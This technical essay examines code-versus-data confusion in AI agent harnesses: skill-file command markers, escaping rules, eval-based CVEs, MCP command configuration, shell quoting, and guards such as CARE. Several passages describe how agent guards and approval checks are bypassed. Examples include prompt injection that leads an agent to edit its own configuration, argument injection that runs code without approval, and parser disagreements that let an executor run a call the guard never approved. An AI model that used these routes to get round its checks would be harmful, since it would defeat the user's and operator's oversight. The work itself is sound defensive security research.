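A text search for `eval` and `shell=True` can miss evaluators that the agent software's own developers wrote, such as Claude Code's skill loader. The loader runs the marked commands in a skill file before the model receives the file, so the model can neither cause nor prevent a mistake at this step.

### Skill files that mention a command

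A loader can look for the command marker with a simple pattern: an exclamation mark, a backtick, any text, and the next backtick. But Markdown also uses backticks to open and close inline code, and this pattern does not distinguish an opening backtick from a closing one. GitHub issue 25792, which a user filed against version 2.1.42 of Claude Code, reduces the resulting fault to one line:

```
`!!` x `y` z
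```

In Markdown, the line `` `!!`x`y` `` contains two pieces of code, `!!` and `y`, with the letter x between them. Claude Code took the second exclamation mark and the backtick after it as the start of a command, and the next backtick as its end. It sent the letter x to the shell, which found no such command. The user encountered the fault in a skill that documents a notation containing `!!`, and the whole skill failed to load.

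The same pattern explains an error that brandonwie.dev's *zsh Backtick Evaluation in Claude Code Skills* (2026) blames on the zsh shell. The skill file contained this legend for a changelog:

```
entry type: `+` (added), `~` (changed),
   `-` (removed), `!` (fixed)
3. Add entry to `{PATH}/CHANGELOG.md`:
```

Each time the skill ran, the shell reported that it could not find the commands `fixed` on line 1 and `3.` on line 2. The blog attributes this to zsh evaluating the file and treating each pair of backticks as an embedded command. If so, zsh should have reported an error about `+` first. The pattern from issue 25792 fits better. It starts at the exclamation mark and captures everything up to the next backtick, which is "(fixed)" on one line and "3. Add entry to" on the next. This accounts for both errors and their line numbers. Bash would have tried to run the same two lines.

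Skill authors worked around the problem by changing their documentation. In *fix*, a workaround for issue 12781, the developer sjnims edited a skill that teaches people to write these commands. The skill already warned that the marker would run if it appeared in a skill file, but the warning itself contained the marker. Loading the skill produced a permission error about a command with line breaks, presumably because the captured text ran on into the next paragraph.

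sjnims replaced the exclamation mark with the placeholder `[BANG]`, and relies on the model to turn it back when it explains the syntax to a user. The replacement also made the documentation contradict itself. It now tells readers that examples in skills leave out `[BANG]`, just below several examples that include it.

SynapseAI's *Skill loading evaluates file content against bash permission patterns* reposts issue 37504, a similar case. A skill about writing Bash scripts failed a permission check because its prose mentioned the exclamation mark in backticks, much like the checklist that caused problems for Red Hat's engineers. The suggested fix was to describe the syntax in words. The repost attributes the problem to OpenClaw but links to the issue tracker for Claude Code, a different agent.

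Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix for issue 25792 in version 2.1.47, released on 18 February. The fix probably missed some cases, since issue 37504 must have been filed later. Its number is much higher than any in that release's notes.

The current rule, which requires a line start or whitespace before the marker, leaves the `!!` example and the changelog legend alone, but it would still catch most of sjnims's examples, which follow a space. It also catches the usual way of quoting the marker. To show code that itself contains backticks, Markdown writers put double backticks around it, with a space inside each pair:

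```
Write `` !`make clean` `` to insert the output.
```

The space before the exclamation mark makes Claude Code treat this mention as a command. Anthropic's documentation page for the feature uses the same form, so if somebody saved that page as a skill, Claude Code would try to run the examples. An author can prevent this by leaving out the space, but not when the example has to start a new line, because Anthropic documents no escape character for the marker.

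Permission rules limit the damage. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks each marked command against the user's rules and normally abandons the whole skill if they don't allow it. So if a skill only mentions a marked command, the skill usually fails and nothing runs. But a skill can pre-approve commands through the `allowed-tools` field, and a skill about shell commands may well do so, which could let the mentioned command run.

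In "auto" mode, which asks the user for fewer approvals, a skill usually still loads when it contains a command that would otherwise need approval. Claude Code instead adds an instruction for the model to run the command first, even if the skill's author only quoted it. The model's call then goes through the usual checks.

Anthropic has also added two ways to remove the evaluator. Since version 2.1.91, a setting can disable these commands in most skills. Claude Code then replaces each command with a notice, which also removes quoted examples from the documentation. Since version 2.1.228, in ordinary sessions on the user's own machine, Claude Code doesn't run marked commands in skills downloaded from the user's claude.ai account. Unless the setting is on, it passes them to the model as plain text. This preserves the documentation, and no arrangement of backticks can trigger a command because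 nothing on the machine acts on the marker.

### Backslashes before dollar signs

Skill files can also contain placeholders. Claude Code replaces `$0` with the first word that the user typed after the skill's name, `$1` with the second, and `$ARGUMENTS` with all of them. An author who wants the characters themselves, as in a price of $1.00, puts a backslash in front. If the user's second word is `report`, the rule works like this:

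| In the skill file | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| `$1` | `report` |
| `\$1` | `$1` |
| `\\$1` | `\\report` |

No row produces a single backslash followed by `$1` or `report`. Adding more backslashes does not help, because Anthropic specifies that only a single backslash escapes a placeholder.

Claude Code removes the backslash from `\$1` in a skill, which alters text that occurs in practice. If a skill for Windows contains the path `C:\logs\$1`, the model receives `C:\logs$1`. The shell command `awk "{print \$1}"` prints the first column of a table, and needs the backslash to stop the shell from replacing `$1` with its own value. Without it, the command the model receives will normally print whole lines. An author who notices the problem can avoid it by using single quotes in the command.

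In the terms of language-theoretic security, D(E(M)) = M fails for these texts because they have no encoding E under the rule. The usual repair is to treat two backslashes before a placeholder as one literal backslash. An author would then type 2n + 1 backslashes before `$1` to produce n backslashes followed by a literal `$1`, so every such text would have an encoding.

Variables such as `${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}`, which stands for the skill's own directory, can't be escaped, so a skill that explains this variable can't show its name in that form. Claude Code also replaces these variables after inserting the user's words, so if a user types the variable's name in a question, the model may receive a directory path instead. Log4j had the same flaw with log messages. The harm here is slight, because these variables only supply details such as paths and session numbers. Claude Code handles other placeholders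 better, leaving `$1` unchanged when it appears in the user's words.

Authors can probably avoid all these gaps by moving the text to a supporting file, since Anthropic describes the substitutions only for the main skill file and a few of its settings.

### Frameworks that evaluated strings

vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder made a plainer mistake by passing tool-call values to `eval` (CVE-2025-9141). The repaired parser uses `ast.literal_eval`, a standard Python function that accepts only literals such as numbers, strings and lists. This follows the language-theoretic advice to use the weakest language that will do the job. A very large or deeply nested literal can still crash the program, but it can't call a function.

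Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a framework for building agents, had a similar fault in a search filter (CVE-2026-26030). Its in-memory vector store finds documents with similar meanings, and a program can narrow the search with a condition, such as requiring the city to be Paris. The framework wrote the condition as Python source code, with the value between quotation marks, and evaluated it. The value could come from the model's tool call. As in Ray and Ligatti's simplified SQL, the program's quotation marks gave no protection, because a quotation mark inside the value could end the string early and the text after it could be evaluated as code.

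Semantic Kernel inspected the parsed expression before running it, but the check missed some dangerous constructs. Microsoft's fix, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, accepts only the kinds of expression on an allowlist. This is much stricter, though a filter that compared the stored city directly with the value would not need to evaluate any source code.

LangChain, another agent framework, could treat ordinary saved data as an object to rebuild (CVE-2025-68664). When LangChain saves a program's state as JSON, it stores an ordinary dictionary, a set of named values, as it is. It stores one of its own objects as a dictionary with a special key, `lc`, and a description of the object to rebuild. The saving functions did not escape ordinary dictionaries that contained the same key, so if one arrived from outside, perhaps in the metadata of a model's reply, LangChain saved it as data and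 later loaded it as an object. This could expose secrets from the program's environment or create objects with side effects.

The condition that failed has the same form as the one for printing and parsing code:

load(save(v)) = v for every value v.

LangChain's developers fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the `langchain-core` package, which mark such dictionaries when saving them so that they load as plain data. The new versions also restrict which objects the loader may create and no longer read secrets from the environment by default. These changes limit the damage if the marking misses a value.

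Claude Code had related but harmless bugs. The settings at the top of a skill file are written in YAML, a data format in which a value's characters determine whether it is read as text, a number or a list. A skill named `3000` therefore had its name read as a number, which crashed Claude Code. A hint in square brackets was read as a list and also caused a crash. Anthropic fixed both bugs by converting the values back to text.

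The release notes also list ordinary injection faults. Version 2.1.101 fixed a command injection in the code that looks for language servers, which are programs that help editors analyse code. Version 2.1.110 strengthened the "Open in editor" feature against file names that could inject commands. Both faults, like the one in the pull-request example, were in the harness, the code that surrounds the model.

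### MCP configuration files that name a command

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. With its local transport, called stdio, the agent's software starts a tool server on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output. A configuration file names the program to start:

```json
{"mcpServers": {
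  "notes": {"command": "notes-server", "args": ["--read-only"]}
}}
```

Anthropic's development kits for MCP start whatever command the configuration names, even if the program is not an MCP server. In April 2026, the security company OX Security called this a design flaw in MCP itself. OX found products in which outsiders could supply the command, for example through a web page or a marketplace for tools, or by using prompt injection to make an agent edit its own configuration. It estimated that the affected software had been downloaded more than 150 million times and that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. Anthropic replied that the transport was working as intended and that developers were responsible for controlling what went into the configuration.

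Download counts are a poor measure of how many people were at risk. They include repeated and automatic downloads, and an installation is exposed only if someone untrusted can write to its configuration.

Anthropic is right that the protocol does not confuse code with data. The `command` field is meant to hold code, and the software starts the program it names. Ray and Ligatti's definition would still count a command from an untrusted source as an injection, but only because the programmer's intent is not part of the definition. The protocol's main difficulty is controlling who may write to the field, which escaping rules cannot do.

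In the products OX examined, any web form that let strangers fill in the `command` field also let them run programs, whatever the developers meant it to collect. Some products allowed only certain program names but accepted arguments that made a permitted program run other commands. Their developers confused code with data, because they treated the arguments as values when the program would interpret them as instructions. A safer product would let users choose a server by name and take the command from a list written by an administrator, just as a web program can choose a database column name from a fixed list.

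OX has a stronger case about where to make repairs. A change to Anthropic's development kits would reach many products at once, and Google's experience suggests that programmers will keep misusing an interface that makes misuse easy. The kit could require a wrapper type for commands, as Google does for SQL, so that code passing a string from a web form to the transport would fail to compile or fail a type check. A filter in the kit would not be enough, because the same command may be legitimate from an administrator and dangerous from a stranger.

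Anthropic's Claude Code shows how easily developers can make mistakes about what is authorized to run. It can read a list of MCP servers from a project's `.mcp.json` file, which anyone who can change the project can edit. Before version 2.1.69 (March 2026), the dialog that asks whether to trust a folder silently enabled every server in the file on the first run, although users were supposed to approve each one. Version 2.1.51 had already fixed two other settings whose commands could run before the user had trusted the folder. The release notes don't mention a misread string in either case.

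Project skills raise the same question, because a skill can both contain a marked command and pre-approve it. In August 2026, Anthropic's documentation said that these approvals took effect only after the user trusted the folder. By October, Anthropic warned that they apply even in non-interactive runs in folders the user has never trusted. It advises reviewing the approvals in a repository's skills before running Claude Code there. Better parsing of the marker would not protect someone who skipped this review.

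### An audit of one agent's source code

A larger collection of faults comes from OpenClaw, an agent that runs on people's own computers and can use their files, shell and messaging programs. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the OpenClaw code that builds prompts, parses the model's output, loads skills, runs tools and checks permissions. They collected 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and recovered the faulty JavaScript or TypeScript code for 446 of them.

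Command injection accounts for 30 of the 446 OpenClaw advisories, or about 7%. Four classes of missing or faulty access checks account for 126, and another 31 involve file paths that lead outside a permitted folder. Perfectly separating code from data would therefore have left many of OpenClaw's disclosed faults in place. The command injection count does not include every way of running text by mistake, since the advisories fall into 84 classes and some of the others may contain related faults.

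Zhang and colleagues used the collection to build ClawAudit, a set of rules for two programs that scan source code, Semgrep and CodeQL. They wrote 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, based on 229 advisories from before April, and then tested them once on 217 later advisories:

| Scanner | Detected with standard rules | Detected with ClawAudit added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

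The standard rules did somewhat better on command injection advisories. Over both periods, Semgrep detected 43.3% of them without ClawAudit and 73.3% with it. Programmers have known about this kind of fault for decades, so general-purpose scanners already check for it.

The detection rates are probably too high. Zhang and colleagues counted an advisory as detected if the scanner flagged anything in any file the repair changed, even if the warning was unrelated to the fault. Rules that produce more warnings will score higher on this measure whether or not they find more faults. The researchers acknowledge that it may overcount. A useful comparison would have been how often the same rules flag files with no known fault.

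They also ran the rules on OpenClaw's full code from June 2026, which has 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files, and checked 50 of the warnings by hand. Only six were real faults. Treating the 50 as a random sample gives a plausible range of 6% to 24% for the true proportion of real faults among all the warnings. This range is only a rough guide because the researchers sampled across the different rules.

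The rules were particularly weak at detecting incomplete lists of forbidden inputs. Even with ClawAudit added, neither scanner detected more than half of the 16 advisories in this class. A scanner can detect that a list exists, but to find what is missing it would need a full list of what the evaluator accepts.

All the advisories come from one project, so the proportions may differ in other agents. The audit also leaves out faults that depend on the model's judgment or appear only at runtime. A security reviewer might accept about eight warnings for each real fault, but developers would soon switch off an automatic check that blocked their changes at that rate.

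## Shell commands written by a model

The developers of a skill loader or a tool-call parser write the fixed text themselves, so they know where outside text will go. A general shell tool, which most coding agents have, gives them no such knowledge. The model writes a whole line of shell, including any text that it wants to quote, and the harness runs it:

```
{"command": "gh pr create --body \"Removed the call to `make clean`.\""}
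```

The harness can't escape the description because nothing in the string marks it as data. Template strings don't help because the model has already joined the code and the text. The test for "by construction" can't be applied either, because the harness can't determine which tree was intended. The model would have written exactly the same line to include the output of `make clean` in the description.

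The model therefore has to do the quoting, and in shell the meaning of a backtick or an apostrophe depends on the quotes around it. The Open Group specifies that double quotes around `$(...)`, a newer notation for an embedded command, don't affect the text inside it, so the quoting rules start over there. The whole line is usually also inside a JSON string, which has its own rules for quotation marks and backslashes.

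### Seven ways to pass the same description

Suppose the model wants to open a pull request with this description:

```
Don't run `make clean` here. A full rebuild costs $100.
```

It could pass the text to GitHub in several ways, and different characters break each of them.

| Method | Text that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Double quotes | Backticks, dollar signs, double quotes, some backslashes |
| Single quotes | Apostrophes |
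| Unquoted here-document | Backticks, dollar signs, some backslashes, a line equal to the end marker |
| Quoted here-document | A line equal to the end marker |
| File written with a separate tool | None |
| Argument array | None, apart from null bytes |
| Dedicated tool with a body field | None, if the tool doesn't build a shell command |

Inside double quotes, the shell runs `make clean` as a command because it is between backticks. The shell also reads `$100` as the script's first argument followed by two zeros. That argument is normally empty, so the description gives the cost of a rebuild as 00. The model can prevent both errors by putting a backslash before every backtick, dollar sign, double quote and backslash inside the quotes.

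In a single-quoted string, the apostrophe in "Don't" ends the string early. The closing quote then opens a new string that never ends, and the shell reports an error. If the text contains a second apostrophe, the quotes balance and the shell runs any command in backticks between the two apostrophes. The usual fix is to write `'Don'\''t'`, which closes the string, adds an escaped apostrophe and opens another string.

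A here-document gives a command the lines below it as input, up to a line that contains only an end marker, often `EOF`. If the model puts quotation marks around the marker in the opening line, the shell passes the text unchanged. Otherwise, the shell expands dollar signs and backticks in every line, according to GNU's Bash manual.

A quoted here-document handles the sample description correctly, but it fails on text that contains its own end marker. Documentation about shell scripts often does:

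```
gh pr create --title "Document the installer" --body-file - <<'EOF'
The guide now includes this example:

cat > settings.txt <<'EOF'
colour=blue
EOF

Run `make clean` before you try it.
EOF
```

The description ends after `colour=blue`, and `gh` opens a pull request with half the text. The shell then parses the sentence about `make clean` as a command. It runs `make clean` to expand the backticks before it looks for a program called `Run`.

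For any text, there is a here-document end marker that the text doesn't contain, but a model writes from left to right and has to choose the marker before it writes the text. A long, unusual marker is unlikely to appear in the text. Here-documents also limit the agent to one family of shells. In a post titled *Windows 11* on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that Cursor's agent first tries a quoted here-document for every commit message, which fails each time in the Windows shell.

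With a separate file-writing tool, the model puts the description in a JSON field, and ordinary software writes it to disk. The shell command then contains only a file name, as in `gh pr create --body-file description.md`, so the description can't change how the shell parses the command. The examples in re-cinq's guide instead create the file with a quoted here-document, so they still depend on the end marker. Text saved to a file can still be garbled, but this doesn't cause any of it to be executed. *Agent `gh pr create --body-file` corrupts Unicode on Windows*, another report on Cursor's forum, describes garbled dashes and arrows that appeared because the agent's tool saved the file in an encoding that `gh` did not expect.

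An argument array also keeps the description out of the shell, except when the program is a batch file on Windows. This doesn't help if the array's items are `bash`, `-c` and a line of shell code, because Bash then parses that line.

A dedicated tool can send its body field straight to GitHub's web interface, but having a body field doesn't guarantee that the text bypasses the shell. In the original accident with `make clean`, the tool call also had a body field, and the harness pasted it into a shell command. Similarly, the shell expands the text between the double quotes in `gh api -f body="..."` before `gh` receives it, so re-cinq is wrong to list that command as safe because `gh` encodes the value as JSON.

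A prompt can ask a model to use a dedicated tool instead of the shell. One of Flutter's automated workflows tells Google's Gemini to use only the provided tools for GitHub and never to run `git` or `gh` in a shell. This instruction probably makes mistakes rarer, but they remain possible unless the shell tool is removed.

Any description without null bytes can be spelled correctly using the first four methods, but the model has to produce that spelling character by character, and nothing checks the result. In the other three methods, software does the encoding and applies the same rule every time.

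### Names that become code

Short values such as titles and branch names can also contain shell commands. They seem less dangerous than a page of Markdown, and programmers often paste them into commands. When a user gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a task on a branch, which is a named line of development in a repository, Codex set up a container and copied the code into it. SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* explains that Codex did not clean the branch name first, so the container's shell could run commands hidden in the name. The container also held a token that gave access to the user's GitHub account.

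Git forbids spaces in branch names, but this gave no protection because a shell can produce a space from other characters. Users could not rely on looking at the name either. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust hid the end of it behind 94 wide space characters, so Codex's interface showed only `main`. They reported the flaw, which the model did not cause, in December 2025. OpenAI finished fixing the branch-name handling in January 2026, before the flaw became public in March. According to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*, the fix consisted of stricter input validation, shell escaping and controls on tokens.

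The same mistake is common in GitHub Actions, which runs scripts automatically when, for example, somebody opens a pull request. Developers increasingly use it to start agents. A script can refer to the pull request's title like this:

```yaml
- run: echo "Checking ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
```

GitHub's *Script injections* explains that GitHub replaces the expression in double braces with the title before the shell starts. If the title is "Remove `make clean`", the script then contains `make clean` as a command, and the shell runs it. GitHub warns that issue texts, labels, branch names and email addresses can carry code in the same way.

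The remedy is to put the title in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system hands to a program when it starts:

```yaml
- env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
  run: echo "Checking $TITLE"
```

The shell now parses a script that contains only the variable's name, and inserts the title afterward as literal text. The title therefore needs no escaping, although Datadog, whose code scanner flags the unsafe form, describes the variable as a way to escape it "properly". The double quotes around `$TITLE` are still needed, because without them the shell would split the title at spaces and might replace an asterisk with a list of files.

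Other languages need the same fix. In GitHub's action for running JavaScript, an expression pasted into the script becomes code, so the documentation recommends an environment variable there too.

Harness developers can make this mistake with a file path as easily as with a title. OSV's *CVE-2026-35021*, a disputed record, describes a program that put a file path between double quotes in a shell command, where the shell would still run a command embedded in the path. It lists Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK for Python as affected.

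### Values that begin with a dash

An argument array keeps a value away from the shell, but most command-line programs treat an item that begins with a dash as an option. Suppose an agent wants to find every place where a project's documentation mentions `--help`, and the harness runs the search program ripgrep with this array:

```python
["rg", "--help", "."]
```

The text reaches ripgrep intact, but ripgrep treats it as an option and prints its help page instead of searching for the text as the agent intended. This fault, in which a value changes a program's behaviour by being read as an option, is called argument injection.

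Some command options can write files or run other programs. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks on three popular agents that it does not name (RCE stands for remote code execution). Each agent asked for human approval before risky commands but let certain programs run without it. The first allowed a test runner that has an option for choosing another program to run. The second filtered out well-known dangerous options but missed one that writes a file and another that runs a program on the files being searched. The third had a dedicated search tool that added the model's search text to an argument array, where text beginning with a dash became an option. In each case, a single prompt was enough to run code without approval.

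By convention, the argument `--` marks the end of the options, so `["rg", "--", "--help", "."]` searches for the text `--help`. Trail of Bits recommends putting this separator before any value from outside. It works only if the program follows the convention and expects the value in that position. According to Git's manual, `git commit` takes file paths after `--` and the commit message through `-m`, so a message placed after `--` would be treated as a file path. The program may also treat an ordinary argument as code. The text-processing tool `awk`, for instance, takes a program as its first argument, even after `--`.

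A fixed wrapper is a function that chooses the program, its options and their order, and accepts only values from the model. If the model needs a choice of options, the wrapper can offer each one as a separate field:

```python
def search(text: str, ignore_case: bool = False):
    command = ["rg", "--fixed-strings"]
    if ignore_case:
        command.append("--ignore-case")
    return subprocess.run(command + ["--", text, "."])
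```

No value of `text` can add an option to this command, provided that Python, the operating system and ripgrep handle the array correctly. `--fixed-strings` also stops ripgrep from interpreting the search text as a pattern, in which a dot, for example, would match any character.

Such wrappers restrict the model to the features the developer thought of. Trail of Bits considers them much better than a list of approved programs, but less effective than a sandbox, which limits what any command can reach.

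### Guards that match command text

Many agents keep the general shell tool and put a guard in front of it. The simplest kind searches the command for forbidden text, such as `make clean`. But the guard searches the characters that the model wrote, while the shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables and runs embedded commands before it starts a program. These lines all do the same thing:

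```
make clean
"make" clean
tool=make; $tool clean
```

A pattern that matches the first line misses the other two. More patterns would catch them, but the same shell command can be written in unlimited ways, some of which depend on values that do not appear in the command. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a 2026 survey of eleven open-source agents, found that ten left the path from the model's command to the shell open to attack.

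A guard that parses only part of the shell language can fail on the parts it doesn't parse. A guard in the agent OpenClaw treated the text of here-documents as data and skipped it. OpenClaw's *fix(security): block command substitution in unquoted heredoc bodies* made the guard refuse text that contains embedded commands when the end marker has no quotation marks.

The guard also has to parse options the way each program does. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Claude Code's check for read-only commands (CVE-2025-66032). Attackers could bypass the check partly by using abbreviated options, which are a feature of individual programs rather than the shell.

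Text matching also refuses commands that do no harm. A guard that forbids `make clean` will block this one:

```
git commit -m 'Stop calling make clean before a release'
```

The forbidden words are part of a message, and the shell would never run them. The problem also occurs outside shell guards. pickles.news' *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision* reports that a commit message naming a file called HERMES.md made a Claude Code request fail with a billing error. Blocking every embedded command is a blunter policy, and Good First Issue's *Repository Issues* lists a request for Google's Gemini CLI to make such a block configurable.

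### CARE's check before execution

CARE, the guard that Liu and colleagues built, combines parsing with knowledge of what common programs do. It receives one command at a time and some information about the file system, but not the conversation that led to the command.

CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form without running any of it. It removes wrappers such as `bash -c`, simplifies the quoting and decodes some kinds of disguised text. It then parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. The first depends on what the program and its options usually do, the second on which files the command touches, and the third on whether it matches any of 139 known dangerous patterns. The fourth reflects suspicious structure in the parse tree. The total is

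0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure.

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and refuses one that scores 0.35 or more. It refuses commands in between if one kind of evidence, such as an attempt to write to a protected file, is strong enough, and it sends the rest to a language model. In one example, a command set another script to run when the shell closed. Only the program score was above zero, at 0.60, so the total was 0.18. The language model detected the danger and refused the command.

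Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones, which they had kept apart from the commands used for tuning:

| Guard | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0% |
| Language model alone | 67.3% | 11.2% |
| CARE without its language model | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% |

CARE took 2.32 milliseconds per command on average, or 0.34 without the language model, which it consulted for 23 of the 549 commands. The text patterns blocked no safe command. But none of the test sets was designed around commands that merely quote a dangerous one, like the commit message above, so the figures don't measure how well any of the guards handles such commands.

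CARE blocked more safe commands in later tests, between 8% and 13%, partly because Liu and colleagues had included harmless commands that look dangerous. They also had a model write 600 commands from descriptions of attacks, and ran them in a sandbox. Without a guard, 74.8% of the commands succeeded. With CARE, 52.5% succeeded, but this fell to 37.3% when CARE ran without its language model, which had let through commands that the fixed rules would have stopped. The same language model had written the commands, which Liu and colleagues suggest may explain the result.

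Even the best of these rates would produce many wrong decisions. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of commands are dangerous, CARE would block about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands in every 10,000, along with about 90 safe ones. More than half of the commands it blocked would therefore be safe.

### What a parser can settle

Parsing contributed surprisingly little to CARE's success. When Liu and colleagues switched off parse-tree analysis, the version without a language model still blocked 73.2% of the dangerous commands. Without its knowledge of programs and their options, it blocked only 42.3%.

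These two commands show why:

```
echo 'make clean'
sh -c 'make clean'
```

In both lines, a parser can establish that the quoted words are literal text, which the shell reading the line will not run. That is enough to show that the commit message mentioning `make clean` is safe. But the second line passes the quoted words to another shell, which runs them, much as `os.system` does in Python.

Other questions depend on things outside the command. `make test` is easy to parse, but its effect depends on the project's Makefile, which an attacker may have changed. A variable's value may change before the command runs. An agent can also download a file with one command, make it executable with a second and run it with a third. CARE judges each command separately, and Liu and colleagues leave such sequences outside its scope.

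A parser cannot determine whether the model meant to embed a command. ``--body "Built on `date`"`` may be a deliberate way to insert the date, while ``--body "Removed `make clean`"`` is almost certainly a mistake, but the two have the same structure. A guard can avoid guessing by refusing both and telling the model to pass the description in a file. A model that wants the date can run `date` first and copy the result. The guard can then accept only approved programs with literal arguments, but it still needs rules for each program's options, because `sh -c 'make clean'` would pass if `sh` were approved.

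## Tests of whether components read the same tool call alike

A guard can check a call to a dedicated tool more easily than a line of shell, because the title, description and branch name each have their own field. But the call is still sent as text, and the guard and the executor may use different parsers to turn it into fields. In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz measured how often such parsers get different calls from identical bytes, and tested ways to prevent it.

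### What JSON leaves open

JSON's grammar determines where each name and value begins and ends, but programs can differ in how they use them. Bray's *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (2017), the standard for JSON, only recommends that the names in an object be unique, and says that software behaves unpredictably when they are not. For a repeated name, many programs keep the last value, others report an error, and some return every value.

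Suppose a tool has one numeric field, `count`, with a default of 10:

| Open choice | Arguments | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | `{"count": 1, "count": 2}` | 1, 2 or an error |
| Letter case | `{"Count": 2}` | `count` is 2, or `count` is missing |
| Type | `{"count": "12"}` | The text "12", the number 12 or an error |
| Undeclared field | `{"count": 2, "note": "x"}` | `note` kept, `note` dropped or an error |
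| Default | `{}` | `count` is missing, or `count` is 10 |

Bray also lets programs limit the size and precision of numbers. Programs that use the common 64-bit floating-point format agree exactly on integers only up to 2⁵³ − 1.

A tool's schema lists its fields and their types, which settles some of these questions. But an ordinary schema accepts undeclared fields unless it sets `additionalProperties` to false. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol recommends that setting for tools that take no parameters.

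If a guard and an executor read the same tool call differently, the executor can run a call that the guard never approved, while the log records the approved one.

### Identical bytes, different calls

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent identical bytes to 17 configurations of existing software, 12 of them parsers and five schema validators. The test tool's three fields were an action, a path and a count. A generator wrote documents that each tested one of the open choices, along with ordinary documents as controls. The test program converted the results to a standard form before comparing them, so that differences in layout wouldn't count.

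The deployed parsers agreed on all the ordinary documents. On 22 documents with repeated or disguised names, 43 of the 55 pairs of parsers disagreed at least once. The parsers differed in which copy of a repeated name they used and which spellings they treated as the same name. In 30 of the 43 pairs, one parser returns whatever names it finds and the other fills in only the fields that the tool declares.

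The researchers designed the documents to provoke disagreement, and the 11 deployed parsers include three settings of Python's JSON library and two versions of one Go library, so these figures don't show how often real agents combine parsers that disagree.

Two official MCP development kits agreed on all 22 of these documents but differed on types. Of the 22 inputs testing types that at least one kit accepted, the other rejected 21. Twenty of those were integers too large for 64 bits and one was a number in quotation marks, so the 21 rejections reflect only two design differences. A rejection is safer than a different interpretation because the call fails instead of doing something else.

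The researchers also collected tool schemas from 106 public MCP servers. Of 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 led to different arguments or verdicts. For 17 of these, the validators disagreed about whether the schema was valid. The other 541 gave different arguments depending on whether a component filled in defaults. This can happen without an attacker. When a test tool had an optional field with a default, five of six commercial models left the field out in all 40 of their calls. The difference matters only if the default changes what the tool does or what the guard decides.

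Fixing one parser can create a new disagreement between components. According to OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity*, the SDK ignored letter case in field names before version 1.3.1, and its developers fixed this by switching to a case-sensitive decoder. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that the new decoder treated a name followed by a null character as the plain name until a later version corrected the error.

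Go's developers have since added a stricter JSON package, released in version 1.27 (Go, 2026), that rejects objects with duplicate names. According to the Go Blog, such objects have no universally agreed meaning, and attackers have exploited this. The old package still accepts them, and Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* says the old package "will never go away", so a guard and an executor may use different packages for years.

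### JSON text inside a string

A model could also produce malformed calls by copying them from a document. To test this, the researchers gave ten models a document with instructions to copy unusual names and values, byte for byte, into their next tool call. In 250 trials, no model wrote a repeated or disguised name into the call itself.

For seven of the models, however, the provider or an intermediary had already parsed the call, which would hide a repeated name. The researchers could see the raw text in only 75 trials. They ran 120 more trials with visible text, using prompts that explicitly asked for both copies, and again found no repeated name. If the 195 trials were independent, the true rate of repeated names could still plausibly be as high as about 1.5%.

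The models behaved very differently when a tool took JSON text as a string, as 24 of the surveyed tools do. When asked to copy a settings object into such a string, they kept a repeated name in 81 of 86 calls and a name repeated with different capitalisation in 82 of 84. When the researchers replayed those 84 calls, a Python guard and a Go executor read different values in 82 of them.

A harmless example shows why this is hard to catch:

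```
{"settings": "{\"reply_to\": 9007199254740993}"}
```

Every JSON parser reads the outer call as one field containing a string. The tool then parses that string to get the number of the message to reply to. Python's parser keeps the number exactly, while JavaScript's rounds it to one ending in 2, which may identify another message. The model correctly copied the text, as its task required. The schema only requires a string, so a validator accepts the call, and a guard that checks only the outer call never parses the number.

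Text nested inside a string is therefore the dangerous case, because a model can copy it unchanged from a web page and pass it to the tool's parser. An attacker who wanted to put a repeated name into the call itself would probably need to alter the bytes on their way to the guard.

Nested JSON also arises by accident. *PDE-Agents* (2026) describes a system of agents for engineering simulations, in which one model occasionally encoded its tool arguments twice. The developers made every tool detect such strings and unwrap them repeatedly. This keeps the system running, but a function that unwraps any JSON it finds will also unwrap text that should remain text, such as the contents of a JSON file.

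The same system supports models that write tool calls as text in their ordinary answers. Its parser first tries to read the whole answer as JSON, then looks in Markdown code blocks, and then takes the first passage in braces. If a model quotes a sample call while explaining it, the parser could turn the quotation into a real call unless a later check stops it.

### Parsing once

If a guard with parser G and an executor with parser E both receive the original bytes, they are sure to read the same call only if

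G(b) = E(b) for every byte string b that both accept.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz propose a "shared parse" that avoids this requirement:

1. The software waits for the complete call and parses it once, including any argument that the operator has marked as JSON text.
2. It keeps only the fields in the approved schema, at every level, and fills in the defaults.
3. The guard checks the resulting object, and the executor runs that same object.
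4. If the executor is a separate process, the guard writes the object in a standard form and seals it together with the call's ID, using a key that the two share. The executor checks the seal before parsing.

The standard form contains each name once, no unnecessary escapes, and only numbers that every component reads alike. The executor still has to parse this text, but now it needs only

E(print(c)) = c for every approved call c.

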